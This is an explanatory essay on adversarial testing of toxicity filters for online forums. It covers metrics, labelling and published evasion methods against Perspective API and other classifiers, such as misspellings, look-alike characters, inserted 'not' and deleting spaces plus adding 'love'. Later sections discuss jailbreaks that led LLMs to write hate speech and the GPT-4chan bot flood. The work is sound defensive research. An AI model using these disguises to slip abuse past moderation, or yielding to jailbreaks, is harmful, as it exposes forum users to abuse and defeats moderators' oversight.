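# Adversarial Testing of Toxicity Filters in Online Forums

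## Toxicity filters in online forums and what it means for one to be robust

A toxicity filter is a kind of safety classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It scores a forum post for abuse, such as insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity, so that the forum can remove the post, hide it or send it to a moderator. Many researchers use the definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for online discussion. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives that definition as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation".

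Some users reword their posts until the filter lets them through. Adversarial testers imitate these users by writing text meant to defeat the filter, by hand or with software, and they count how often they succeed.

### The path of a comment

If a member of a neighbourhood forum replies to a notice about a lost dog with "Only an idiot leaves that gate open," the forum's software passes the text to a toxicity filter, which returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The forum acts if the score reaches a set threshold. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this approach on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, that began in November 2023 and included 100,000 members. Software scored each post and comment almost as soon as it appeared, and Nextdoor hid anything that scored 0.70 or higher from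 the newsfeeds of half the members. Those members saw 95% fewer offensive posts.

If the reply scores below the threshold, the forum publishes it and relies on readers to report it, but reports are slow. In an earlier trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, probably because most readers saw a comment before anyone reported it.

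Human moderators review both posts that users report and posts that filters flag. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) explains that on Reddit, user reports share a queue with posts caught by AutoModerator, a rule-based tool that each community configures, and volunteer moderators approve or remove each item. A large platform has far more posts than its reviewers can read, so the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranks posts by score and sends reviewers only the highest-scoring ones they have time to read. Under that scheme, rewording a post to lower its score can also keep it from human reviewers.

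Human moderators often overrule the software. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions, 44% of them by bots, in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disagreed in about one case in seven. Of the disputes that a bot opened and a human closed, 93% began with the bot removing a comment and a human restoring it. The communities had volunteered their logs and were mostly political, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

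An author whose post is removed can appeal. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, reviews appeals on its own support forum within seven days and reinstates the post if the appeal succeeds. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that successful appeals show the minimum number of wrong removals but cannot be used to estimate the total, because people who appeal differ from those who do not. Successful appeals also provide no evidence about abuse that the filter missed, because authors do not appeal when their posts are published.

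### Four kinds of filter

The oldest type of filter is a list of forbidden words and patterns, written by moderators, that software searches for in each post. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025) put the delay at under a millisecond on an ordinary processor and expect a list to remove about 5 to 10% of the most blatant abuse. A list does not learn, and it treats an insult the same as a complaint that quotes the insult. It also misses any word that nobody thought to add.

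A small trained model learns from comments that people have labelled. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a classifier for Wikipedia that counted runs of up to five characters and learned how strongly each run pointed towards a personal attack. Character runs worked better than whole words, which the paper attributes to the erratic spelling of online comments, especially expletives. Newer small models start from a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language, which developers then adjust, or fine-tune, on labelled comments. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen fine-tuned DistilBERT on 2,613 game-chat messages in 49 minutes without a graphics processor. They estimate that running it costs $5 per million messages and takes a tenth of a second per message. A simpler classifier cost them 50 cents per million. These figures exclude labelling, which is the larger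 expense.

A forum that uses a scoring service sends each post to another company's model and gets a score back. The best known service is Jigsaw's Perspective API, which has been free since 2017 but will end after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. According to *Optimus* (2025), Jigsaw built Perspective on a multilingual relative of DistilBERT and trained it on forum comments, while OpenAI's moderation service uses a fine-tuned version of its GPT language model. A forum that uses a service needs no labeled data or hardware of its own, but it can't control what the model learned or when the owner changes it.

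An LLM moderator is a toxicity filter that uses a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can write and judge text on instruction. Discourse's *Setting up toxicity detection in your community* tells administrators to write a prompt that defines toxic content for their own forum, and advises that the narrower the focus, the better. This advice came from Discourse's experience with an older module, which scored every new post with a fixed model and could flag those above a set threshold. Discourse found that the module suited forums run by commercial brands with no tolerance for rudeness but produced too many flags in more relaxed communities.

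The more flexible models are also slower and more expensive. In the tests reported in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), which classified posts for suicide risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 took 0.56 seconds per post and cost $1.05 per thousand posts, while the larger Claude Fable 5 cost $7.13 per thousand. These prices are roughly 200 and 1,400 times that of the fine-tuned DistilBERT. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) compared seven models on a message of 1,000 bytes. Prices per million messages ranged from about $35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to $4,450 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro, and delays ranged from 0.6 to 13 seconds.

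Large platforms therefore tend to keep LLMs for the hard cases, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose a typical cascade, in which a word list checks every post, then a small model publishes those it rates below 5% likely to be toxic and removes those it rates above 95%. Only the posts in between go to an LLM, and a person reviews any that are still in doubt. A post that gets a low enough score from the small model never reaches the LLM, so the cascade can be as easy to fool as the small model.

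### Counting errors

A miss is an abusive post that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless post that it flags. Wulczyn and colleagues report enough about their Wikipedia classifier to fill in a table of both. In their random sample 0.9% of comments were personal attacks. With the threshold at 0.425, these are the counts to expect per 100,000 comments:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
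|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 567 | 333 (misses) | 900 |
| Not an attack | 333 (false alarms) | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of abusive posts that the filter flags, here 567 of 900, or 63%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here also 567 of 900. The two are equal because the researchers chose the threshold at which misses and false alarms are equal in number. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99.3%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.1%. When abuse is rare, accuracy depends very little on how much of it a filter catches.

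Even where abuse is common, one accuracy figure can cover opposite faults. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen tried a simple classifier and an older LLM, GPT-3.5, on chat from the game Dota 2. Both were right about 80% of the time. The classifier had a precision of 94% and a recall of 61%, so it left players alone and let plenty of abuse past, while GPT-3.5 had a precision of 63% and a recall of 84%. (The LLM saw only 100 messages, so its figures are rough.)

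A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, and the model doesn't determine where to set it. Nextdoor acted on Perspective scores from 0.70, while *Optimus* counted text as toxic from 0.5. Errors also depend on how close posts score to the threshold. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts with harmful images that the social network Bluesky had failed to label, and found that 22 had scored at least 0.55 but below the threshold. To compare filters without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

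### Where the labels come from

All of these measures require someone to first decide which comments are abusive. Much English-language work relies on two datasets of comments, both labelled by paid crowd workers.

One dataset comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten people judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Because attacks are rare, only about a third of the comments came from a random sample. The rest were posted around the time Wikipedia blocked a user for personal attacks, and 17% of these comments were attacks. Jigsaw later released 159,571 talk-page comments for a public competition, with six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Researchers usually mean this set when they refer to "the Jigsaw data".

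CivilComments contains comments written between 2015 and 2017 on independent English-language news sites, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Borkan and colleagues had 1.8 million of them rated as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and 8% were labeled toxic. The dataset gives the share of raters who considered each comment toxic, and researchers usually label a comment toxic if at least half did. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, note that two thirds of the comments they studied had exactly four raters. Two of those four are enough to label a comment toxic, so one rater's change of mind can change the label.

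Raters often disagree. On the Wikipedia comments, their agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Precise criteria seem to help. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators used a list of types of personal attack, such as vulgar insults, condescension and accusations of stupidity, and gave the same answer on 96 of 100 comments. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.69, because two annotators who label nearly every comment harmless would agree on about 87 of 100 by chance.

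Some of the disagreement comes from missing context. The CivilComments raters saw each comment without the one it answered, and a sharp reply can be an insult in one thread and a joke in another. Some comes from the definition of toxicity, which depends on whether a comment would drive a person away. People differ in what drives them away, so it matters who does the rating. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares pools of reviewers who decide by a majority vote of five. A pool matched to Reddit gave women 5.0 points less protection than one matched to the general population, and men 0.8 points less. With twenty reviewers voting, the gap for women was still 4.7 points, so adding reviewers from the same pool did not close it.

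To make use of disagreement among raters, Wulczyn and colleagues trained some models on the share of raters who considered a comment an attack, so that seven votes out of ten became 0.7, and others on the majority verdict. The models trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority verdict. Their scores predict the share of raters who would consider a comment an attack.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary change

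Write *x* for a comment and *f*(*x*) for the filter's decision, 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Write *y*(*x*) for the true label, 1 if human readers who apply the forum's rules find the comment abusive and 0 if they do not. A tester starts from a seed comment *x* that the filter gets right, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*), and turns it into a new text *x′*. The new text is an adversarial example if

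*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *y*(*x′*) = *y*(*x*).

A successful attack changes the filter's output without changing the true label. Rewriting the reply about the gate as "Please shut the gate" would probably get it published, but the filter is right to pass it because the insult is gone. Only human readers can determine whether *y*(*x′*) has stayed the same, so disagreement among raters matters a great deal. If two of four raters called the seed toxic and only one calls the rewording toxic, the official label has changed even though most readers would notice no difference. Seeds that nearly every rater labels toxic give a cleaner test.

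Most attackers want a miss, where the filter passes an abusive text, but the definition also covers a harmless text altered so that the filter flags it.

A filter is robust to deliberate rewording, for a given seed, if its decision stays the same across every rewriting that keeps the label and that the attacker could produce. The last condition matters a lot because someone who misspells words by hand can produce fewer rewritings than someone with software that paraphrases whole sentences. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

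Language also changes when nobody is trying to evade a filter. New slang arrives, the news brings new subjects, and forums use filters trained on communities with different norms. Conversations change as they get longer, too. Yue and Vance found that replies deeper in a thread contain the word "you" more often because people are answering one another. Among non-toxic news comments, none of them written to trick a filter, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%.

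A forum can measure how ordinary changes in language affect its filter by labelling a fresh random sample of recent posts and counting the filter's errors. This works because the people who wrote those posts were not choosing their words to get past the filter. An attacker tries different wordings and posts one that passes, so robustness to attack depends on the worst case among the rewordings the attacker can try, while the random sample gives an average over ordinary posts. Kath and colleagues therefore list drift monitoring and adversarial stress tests as separate audits. Regular retraining on moderators' decisions can keep up with new slang, but it helps less against evasion, because a post that gets past the filter reaches the moderators, and then the training data, only if somebody reports it.

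## Why accuracy on old comments does not show that a filter works

Developers usually test a toxicity filter by collecting old comments, paying people to label them, training the filter on most of them and counting its errors on the rest. The test comments are new to the filter, but they come from the same sites and years as the training comments. A good result shows that the filter would have worked on those sites in those years.

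After a forum turns on a filter, some users change how they write to get past it. Someone whose insult vanishes within seconds can guess that the wording was the problem and try others until one stays up. Old comments, written before the filter was on, contain none of these attempts. For instance, the earliest comments in CivilComments are older than Perspective, so the people who wrote them could not have been trying to get past it.

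A little algebra makes the gap plain. Let *q* be the share of abusive posts whose authors have disguised them, *r* the filter's recall on plain abuse and *r′* its recall on disguised abuse. The recall that the forum actually gets is

(1 − *q*)*r* + *q r′*.

A test on old comments gives an estimate of *r* and almost no information about *q* or *r′*. The disguised posts probably include many that a forum most wants to catch, because the people who wrote them cared enough about reaching the target to try twice. Most language classifiers don't have this problem, since few people try to fool a program that, for example, sorts news articles by subject. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers pay little attention to the robustness of toxicity filters, although people are especially likely to attack them.

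Even the estimate of *r* tends to be too high. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022 and ran publicly available hate speech detectors on them. Average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurred because hate made up only 0.7% of the tweets and average precision falls when the target is rare, but a forum faces the same rarity. Scores on a fixed list of hard cases can also be much higher than scores on real posts. Perspective's identity-attack score had an average precision of 95.1% on HateCheck, a set of English test cases built around known difficulties, and 10.1% on the random English tweets.

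Academic datasets differ from real posts partly because random sampling is expensive. Fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), so researchers take shortcuts to find enough examples. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) explain in *All You Need is "Love"* that one set of labelled tweets began with a search for known hateful phrases. Such a search misses posts that disguise those phrases.

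A forum can learn what its filter misses by collecting the abuse that gets through. These attacks are real, so nobody has to guess what abusers will think of, but each one has already reached its target. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) argue for generating new kinds of attack before abusers do and fixing the weaknesses they expose, because a filter trained on known types of abuse remains vulnerable to types that emerge after release. This costs money and turns up some attacks that no user would ever have tried, but it lets the forum find some of the filter's mistakes before they affect users.

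### Disguises in real posts

"Algospeak" is users' name for wording they adopt to keep automatic moderation from acting on their posts. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), which reports observations of its use on TikTok, gives the example of "seggs" for "sex". Leetspeak, the habit of replacing letters with numbers and symbols, is much older. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) traces it to hackers who may have wanted to keep their pages out of keyword searches, and finds that this kind of disguise became more pronounced after the coronavirus appeared in 2019.

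Many people who disguise words are not abusing anyone. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes a survey of users about the techniques they had tried, including emojis in place of words, invented spellings and words that sound alike. According to the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words on TikTok because the platform had flagged some of its videos on drug policy and extremism almost immediately. A filter that treated disguise as proof of abuse would therefore wrongly flag news reports.

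Other users have worse motives. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) calls the problem "self-compounding" because platforms ban a term, users coin a disguised form to get round the ban, and the cycle repeats. Some members of these communities also communicate through images and sounds, which a text filter can't score.

A disguised comment has to get past the filter and still make sense to readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured both effects in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways, at five strengths, which gave 700 items. Then they asked seven language models whether each item was misinformation and what the original words were. GPT-4o-mini, the model they report in most detail, missed half the statements once they contained about 2.7 code words.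 Altered spellings were much less effective, and the model still flagged more than 80% of the statements with five words altered. But code words were also harder to decode. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word in only 40% of cases when a statement contained a single code word, while it decoded most altered spellings at every strength.

These figures are a rough guide to abuse on forums because the test sentences were about masks and vaccines, a researcher invented the disguises, and language models stood in for human readers. People who share a group's slang would presumably understand more code words than GPT-4o-mini did, so code words would work better within a close community than with a general audience.

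Researchers have also collected disguised spellings from real posts. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences in nine datasets. Their program converts each word to a code for its sound, treats look-alike symbols as the letters they resemble, and groups words that share a code and differ by only a few characters. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) turned the method into a public tool, whose dictionary has more than two million tokens and continues to grow with text from Reddit and Twitter.

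Ye, Le and Lee (*NoisyHate*, 2023) used the same method to build a test. They took toxic comments from CivilComments, found a word in each that strongly affected a model's score, and replaced it with a spelling that real users had written. Crowd workers removed the unconvincing ones, which left 1,339 comments. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the disguised ones.

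The comparison with other filters matters more than the drop. On the original comments Perspective was the worst filter they tried, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was the best, with 91.5%. On the disguised comments Perspective was the best, and no other filter flagged more than 55.7%. A forum that chose its filter by accuracy on the old comments would have picked one that did much worse once people changed their spelling. (The test is somewhat unfair to the rivals, because Ye and colleagues used a BERT model to choose which words to disguise.)

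### The attacks on Perspective in 2017 and 2018

The best-known early attack, described by Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, came within weeks of Perspective's public launch. They took nine rude phrases from the service's demonstration website, most of them insults such as "idiot" or "stupid" aimed at political opponents, and made small edits to the offending words, such as doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding a full stop or space. On 24 February 2017, the original phrases had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. The edited versions scored between 2% and 20%, about as low as harmless text.

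Hosseini and colleagues had no access to the model and tried edits until one worked, as any forum user could. They found that an edit that hid a word in one phrase usually hid it in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such edits and reuse it. In a second experiment, they added "not" to the nine phrases. "They're not stupid" is not an insult, yet the negated phrases still scored between 65% and 84% for toxicity. Nine phrases are too few to show how often either failure happens, but both were easy to produce.

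In a larger study a year later, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers and measured them by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The six detectors that sorted text into two classes scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on test comments from their own dataset, but only between 0.11 and 0.51 on comments from the other datasets, with no attacker involved. When they retrained the models on each dataset, all the designs did about equally well, and they concluded that the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of model.

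Then they attacked all seven models with simple programs that added typos, swapped letters for numbers, inserted or deleted spaces, or appended harmless words. Their most effective attack, which deleted every space in a comment and added the word "love", cut the F1 of all five word-based models to 0.01 or less. The F1 of the character-based models fell from 0.75 to between 0.52 and 0.55, because deleting spaces leaves most of the runs of characters in an insult intact. The attack also lowered the Perspective scores of all nine of Hosseini's phrases to below 0.40, which was then the service's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

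In the same study, Gröndahl and colleagues rescored Hosseini's edited phrases, which now got between 0.38 and 0.94. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model in the meantime. Ye and colleagues rescored two of the edited phrases in 2022 and got 0.88 and 0.86, about as high as the unedited versions had scored in 2017.

In December 2021 Jigsaw also launched a redesigned model that processes text byte by byte instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary. At first it used this model only for ten new languages, not for English. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, tested it on English comments in which a program had replaced up to half the letters with look-alikes. It outperformed every other model tested at every level of disguise, although all the models did worse as more letters were replaced. After extra training on disguised comments, it recovered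 its original performance.

Filters have been slower to improve at interpreting meaning than at recognizing altered spellings. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote new adversarial comments after the update and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, inserted "not" before the offensive words in 800 sentences and report that Perspective was still vulnerable to this method, nine years after Hosseini and colleagues described it.

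All these results describe filters as they were when tested. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without a changelog or version numbers. When other researchers rescored one collection of test prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration when the service closes. Forums that relied on Perspective have to choose a replacement, and nearly a decade of published attacks on Perspective won't show how robust the new filter is.

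### Three objections

Critics can fairly complain that many laboratory attacks look nothing like what users write. Le and colleagues, who build attacks themselves, used three published programs that alter spelling by rule to generate variants of offensive words, then checked how many of them real people had used. For five very common swear words, Reddit users had written 126 of 244 variants from TextBugger, which imitates typing errors. They had written one of 31 from VIPER, which uses accented letters, and none of 31 from DeepWordBug, which uses look-alike characters. In 34 million comments on news sites, only 7.1% of TextBugger's variants appeared. A forum that repaired its filter against DeepWordBug would be preparing for an attack that hardly anybody makes. Some machine-made attacks also garble the insult so badly that no reader would take offence.

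Testers can answer this objection by taking attacks from users. When Le and colleagues generated variants from their own collection of real spellings, 82.4% of them turned up on Reddit and 55.7% in the news comments. Perspective's recall still fell by 14 points on the test that Ye and colleagues built from such spellings. Like old test comments, counts from old posts can't show which disguise people will turn to once a filter blocks their usual one. The objection is a good reason to choose attacks carefully, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing.

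Publishing attacks may also teach abusers how to carry them out. An abuser needs only one rewording that works, while the forum has to deal with all of them, and small forums can't retrain a filter they rent from another company. Hosseini observed that edits carry over from phrase to phrase, which makes a published list more dangerous. Platforms use similar reasoning when they refuse to reveal how their recommendation systems work. The digital rights group EFF calls that a weird argument, because information security engineers expect a good system to keep working even when the adversary understands it.

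EFF's standard is too high for toxicity filters. A well-made cipher stays secure when everyone knows the method because its key is secret, but a filter has no key, and every filter misses some toxic comments. The better reply is that testing and publishing are separate decisions. A forum can attack its own filter without telling anyone. Researchers can publish success rates and types of attack but give the working examples only to the filter's owner. Keeping quiet also protects less than it seems to, since anyone with an account can find the gaps by posting.

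It is harder to answer the objection that a forum with a limited budget should hire another reviewer and leave adversarial testing to researchers. Most abuse may well be undisguised, and filters already miss a lot of it. The Wikipedia classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues built missed 37% of personal attacks in an ordinary sample. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that public models make too many errors to moderate hate speech alone, and that platforms can catch a large share of it only with substantial human review.

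The formula shows when that is right. If one abusive post in ten is disguised and the filter does as well as Perspective did for Ye and colleagues, its recall falls from 81.4% to 80.0%, and a reviewer could easily be worth more than that. But suppose the same tenth comes from people who can test each spelling against the filter before they post. Le and colleagues built a program that did this, and a BERT filter missed 72% of the toxic comments it had caught before the program respelled them. At that rate, a filter with 80% recall would fall to about 74%, and to about 51% if half the abuse came from such people.

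Extra reviewers would not catch many of those posts, because a disguise that gets a post past the filter also keeps it out of the reviewers' queue unless a member reports it. The objection therefore fails on large platforms, where software decides which posts people review. It also fails on forums of any size that attract organised or persistent abusers.

Accuracy on old comments can still be a reasonable guide for small forums where moderators read most posts and can ban individual troublemakers. If most of the abuse there comes from people losing their temper, a few hours of testing reworded comments before choosing a filter is probably enough, and the rest of the money should go to the moderators.

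Forums in between need their own estimate of *q*, and I know of no published figure they could use. A random sample is the best way to get one, but if abuse is as rare as it was on Wikipedia, a forum would have to label about 11,000 posts to find 100 abusive ones. Reading the posts that members reported after the filter passed them takes much less work, but it misses whatever nobody reported. The forum should estimate *q* again whenever it lowers the filter's threshold, because a stricter filter gives more people a reason to disguise what they write.

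## How language models change the threat to forum filters

The share of abusive posts that people disguise depends partly on how much work it takes to disguise them. Large language models reduce that work, since anyone can ask one for twenty versions of the same sentence. They also change what abusive posts look like, how quickly their style changes and what kind of filter checks them. Some of these changes help the people who defend forums.

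### Cheap and varied abuse

A few months before ChatGPT came out, one person showed how much abuse a language model could supply. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots running this model, known as GPT-4chan, posted 30,000 times over two days and accounted for about 10% of the posts on the board. The 10% figure is Kilcher's own, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. Users noticed the flood and argued over whether a bot, a team or a government agent was behind it. Empty posts revealed the bots, which had learned to copy users who posted only a picture but could not post pictures themselves.

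Those bots imitated a board that was already hateful. The episode shows how much one person can post, but not whether the posts would get past a filter.

More abuse does more harm even if the filter catches the same share of it. The Wikipedia classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues built would miss 333 of the 900 personal attacks in 100,000 comments. If bots added another 900 attacks, it would miss 666, and moderators would have 1,467 flagged comments to review instead of 900. Keeping the misses at 333 would require raising the filter's recall from 63% to 81.5%. Varied wording makes the problem worse because a forum can't remove new posts by matching them against old ones. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 791,000 texts about identity groups from eight LLMs by changing the imagined speaker each time, and these texts were more diverse than the answers to direct requests.

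Companies train their LLMs to refuse requests for abuse, and some models now do so consistently. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) prompted each of nine LLMs 1,836 times. Two thirds of these attempts used one of two jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful text. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a home computer, produced 1,253 hateful texts, even though half the prompts asked for something positive or neutral. OpenAI seems to have blocked the two jailbreaks, which came from an earlier study, so its models might still fail against new ones.

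Results in other languages also vary by model. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested LLMs in Singapore's languages. Mistral and Llama 3.1 wrote hateful tweets in about half or more of the attempts across various languages. An attacker needs only one model that complies, so the safest models do little to protect forums.

There is much less evidence from real forums. Researchers have estimated how much text on Reddit is machine-written, but nobody seems to have published a count of machine-written abuse. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (*Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025) ran a detector on comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99. Machine-written text was rare overall, though it reached 8.46% of comments in a community for teenagers in February 2023. Among the discussion communities,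 the highest monthly share was 1.28%, in r/politics, where the machine-written comments showed less conflict than the human ones. A threshold of 0.95 would have doubled the overall estimate.

These figures are weak evidence about abuse because La Cava and colleagues left out comments shorter than 250 tokens, or nearly 200 words. That removed about three quarters of the comments, and most insults are presumably much shorter than 200 words.

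Other recent figures don't show how much forum abuse is AI-generated. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts the AI-generated share of Reddit at about 5%, without separating out abuse. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments did not grow faster in communities for asking questions than in comparison communities. Reddit says it detects about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Kumari, in *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*, but spam is mostly promotion and fake engagement.

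*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measured toxicity on a social network whose only members were LLM agents. As in an earlier study of people, most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic accounts, so banning a few extreme ones would have removed only a small part of the toxicity. It is unclear how far this applies to a forum where people direct the bots.

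Machine-written abuse may therefore be rare on forums, or it may be common but too short for detectors to identify. A forum that gets little of it now could soon get a lot, since Kilcher was able to produce a tenth of the posts on a busy board within a day or two.

### Errors on machine-written text

Developers trained most toxicity filters on comments that people wrote. The main test of how these filters handle text from LLMs is HateBench (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It focuses on hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity that consists of attacks on people because of their identity.

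They took six prompts from earlier research on toxicity in ChatGPT, three meant to elicit negative text about a group and three meant to elicit positive or neutral text. They sent these prompts to six LLMs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) for 34 groups defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality or disability. Each LLM received each prompt three times on its own and three times with each of two jailbreaks, which produced 11,016 responses. Two researchers labelled each response, and a third voted if they disagreed. The labellers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846, compared with 0.45 for the crowd workers who labelled Wikipedia comments. Removing 3,178 refusals left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

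Shen and colleagues ran eight detectors on these texts and compared them by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). They calculated F1 separately for the hateful and harmless texts, then averaged the two. TweetHate, a model trained on tweets, did best with 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852, Meta's LFTW 0.825 and Perspective 0.821. The other four detectors (two versions of Detoxify, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain) scored between 0.730 and 0.785.

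Shen and colleagues also tested the detectors on comments people posted on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. F1 was higher on LLM text than on these human comments for 46 of the 48 pairings of a detector with an LLM. This may be because simple prompts produce plainer hate speech than people write.

GPT-4 is the awkward case. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and the score of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.905 to 0.658. It would be natural to assume that hateful text from GPT-4 was slipping past the filters. However, Perspective's accuracy on harmless text fell from 0.815 to 0.463, which means that it flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts. Together with the F1 scores, these figures make it possible to work out roughly how many hateful texts Perspective caught:

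| Perspective on text from | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 1,079 | 321 |
| Hateful texts flagged | about 1,010 (94%) | about 315 (98%) |
| Harmless texts | 422 | 726 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 78 (18%) | 390 (54%) |
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.878 | 0.621 |

Perspective caught slightly more of the hateful text from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5, but its score fell, mainly because it wrongly flagged non-hateful text more often. A small part of the fall came from GPT-4 producing fewer hateful texts. With the error rates it had on GPT-3.5 text, Perspective would still have scored about 0.84 on GPT-4's mix of hateful and non-hateful texts.

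Shen and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to swearing. GPT-4 often used profanity for emphasis, even in praise, and 53% of its harmless texts contained some, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks bring out profanity even when the text isn't hateful, so the jailbreaks probably caused some of the swearing. People who ask a chatbot to polish a forum post rarely get back text full of profanity, so there would presumably be fewer false alarms on a forum than there were in HateBench.

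Perspective also did worse on a different group when the text was machine-written. On human comments, its F1 score was higher for texts about gay people (0.804) than for texts about straight people (0.757). On machine-written text, it was lower for texts about gay people (0.667) than for texts about straight people (0.834). A forum that has checked its filter for bias on human comments can't assume that the result holds for text from an LLM.

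In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues used programs to reword hateful texts, and most of the reworded texts got past the three detectors they attacked.

The LLMs in HateBench are now old. Becker and colleagues repeated the study with the original six plus GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-7B-Instruct. When they rescored the original texts, every detector they retested did worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 was 0.613 on GPT-4 and 0.933 on GPT-3.5. They conclude that detectors still struggle with newer LLMs, but their data support only part of that claim. Three of the OpenAI models produced no hateful text, so their output can reveal false alarms but not misses. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

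Becker and colleagues also found a new set of false alarms. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, many of which simply contained the word "gay". Because this pattern doesn't appear in the original results, they suspect it was caused by their own thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise F1. If so, choosing thresholds this way can produce hundreds of false alarms about one group.

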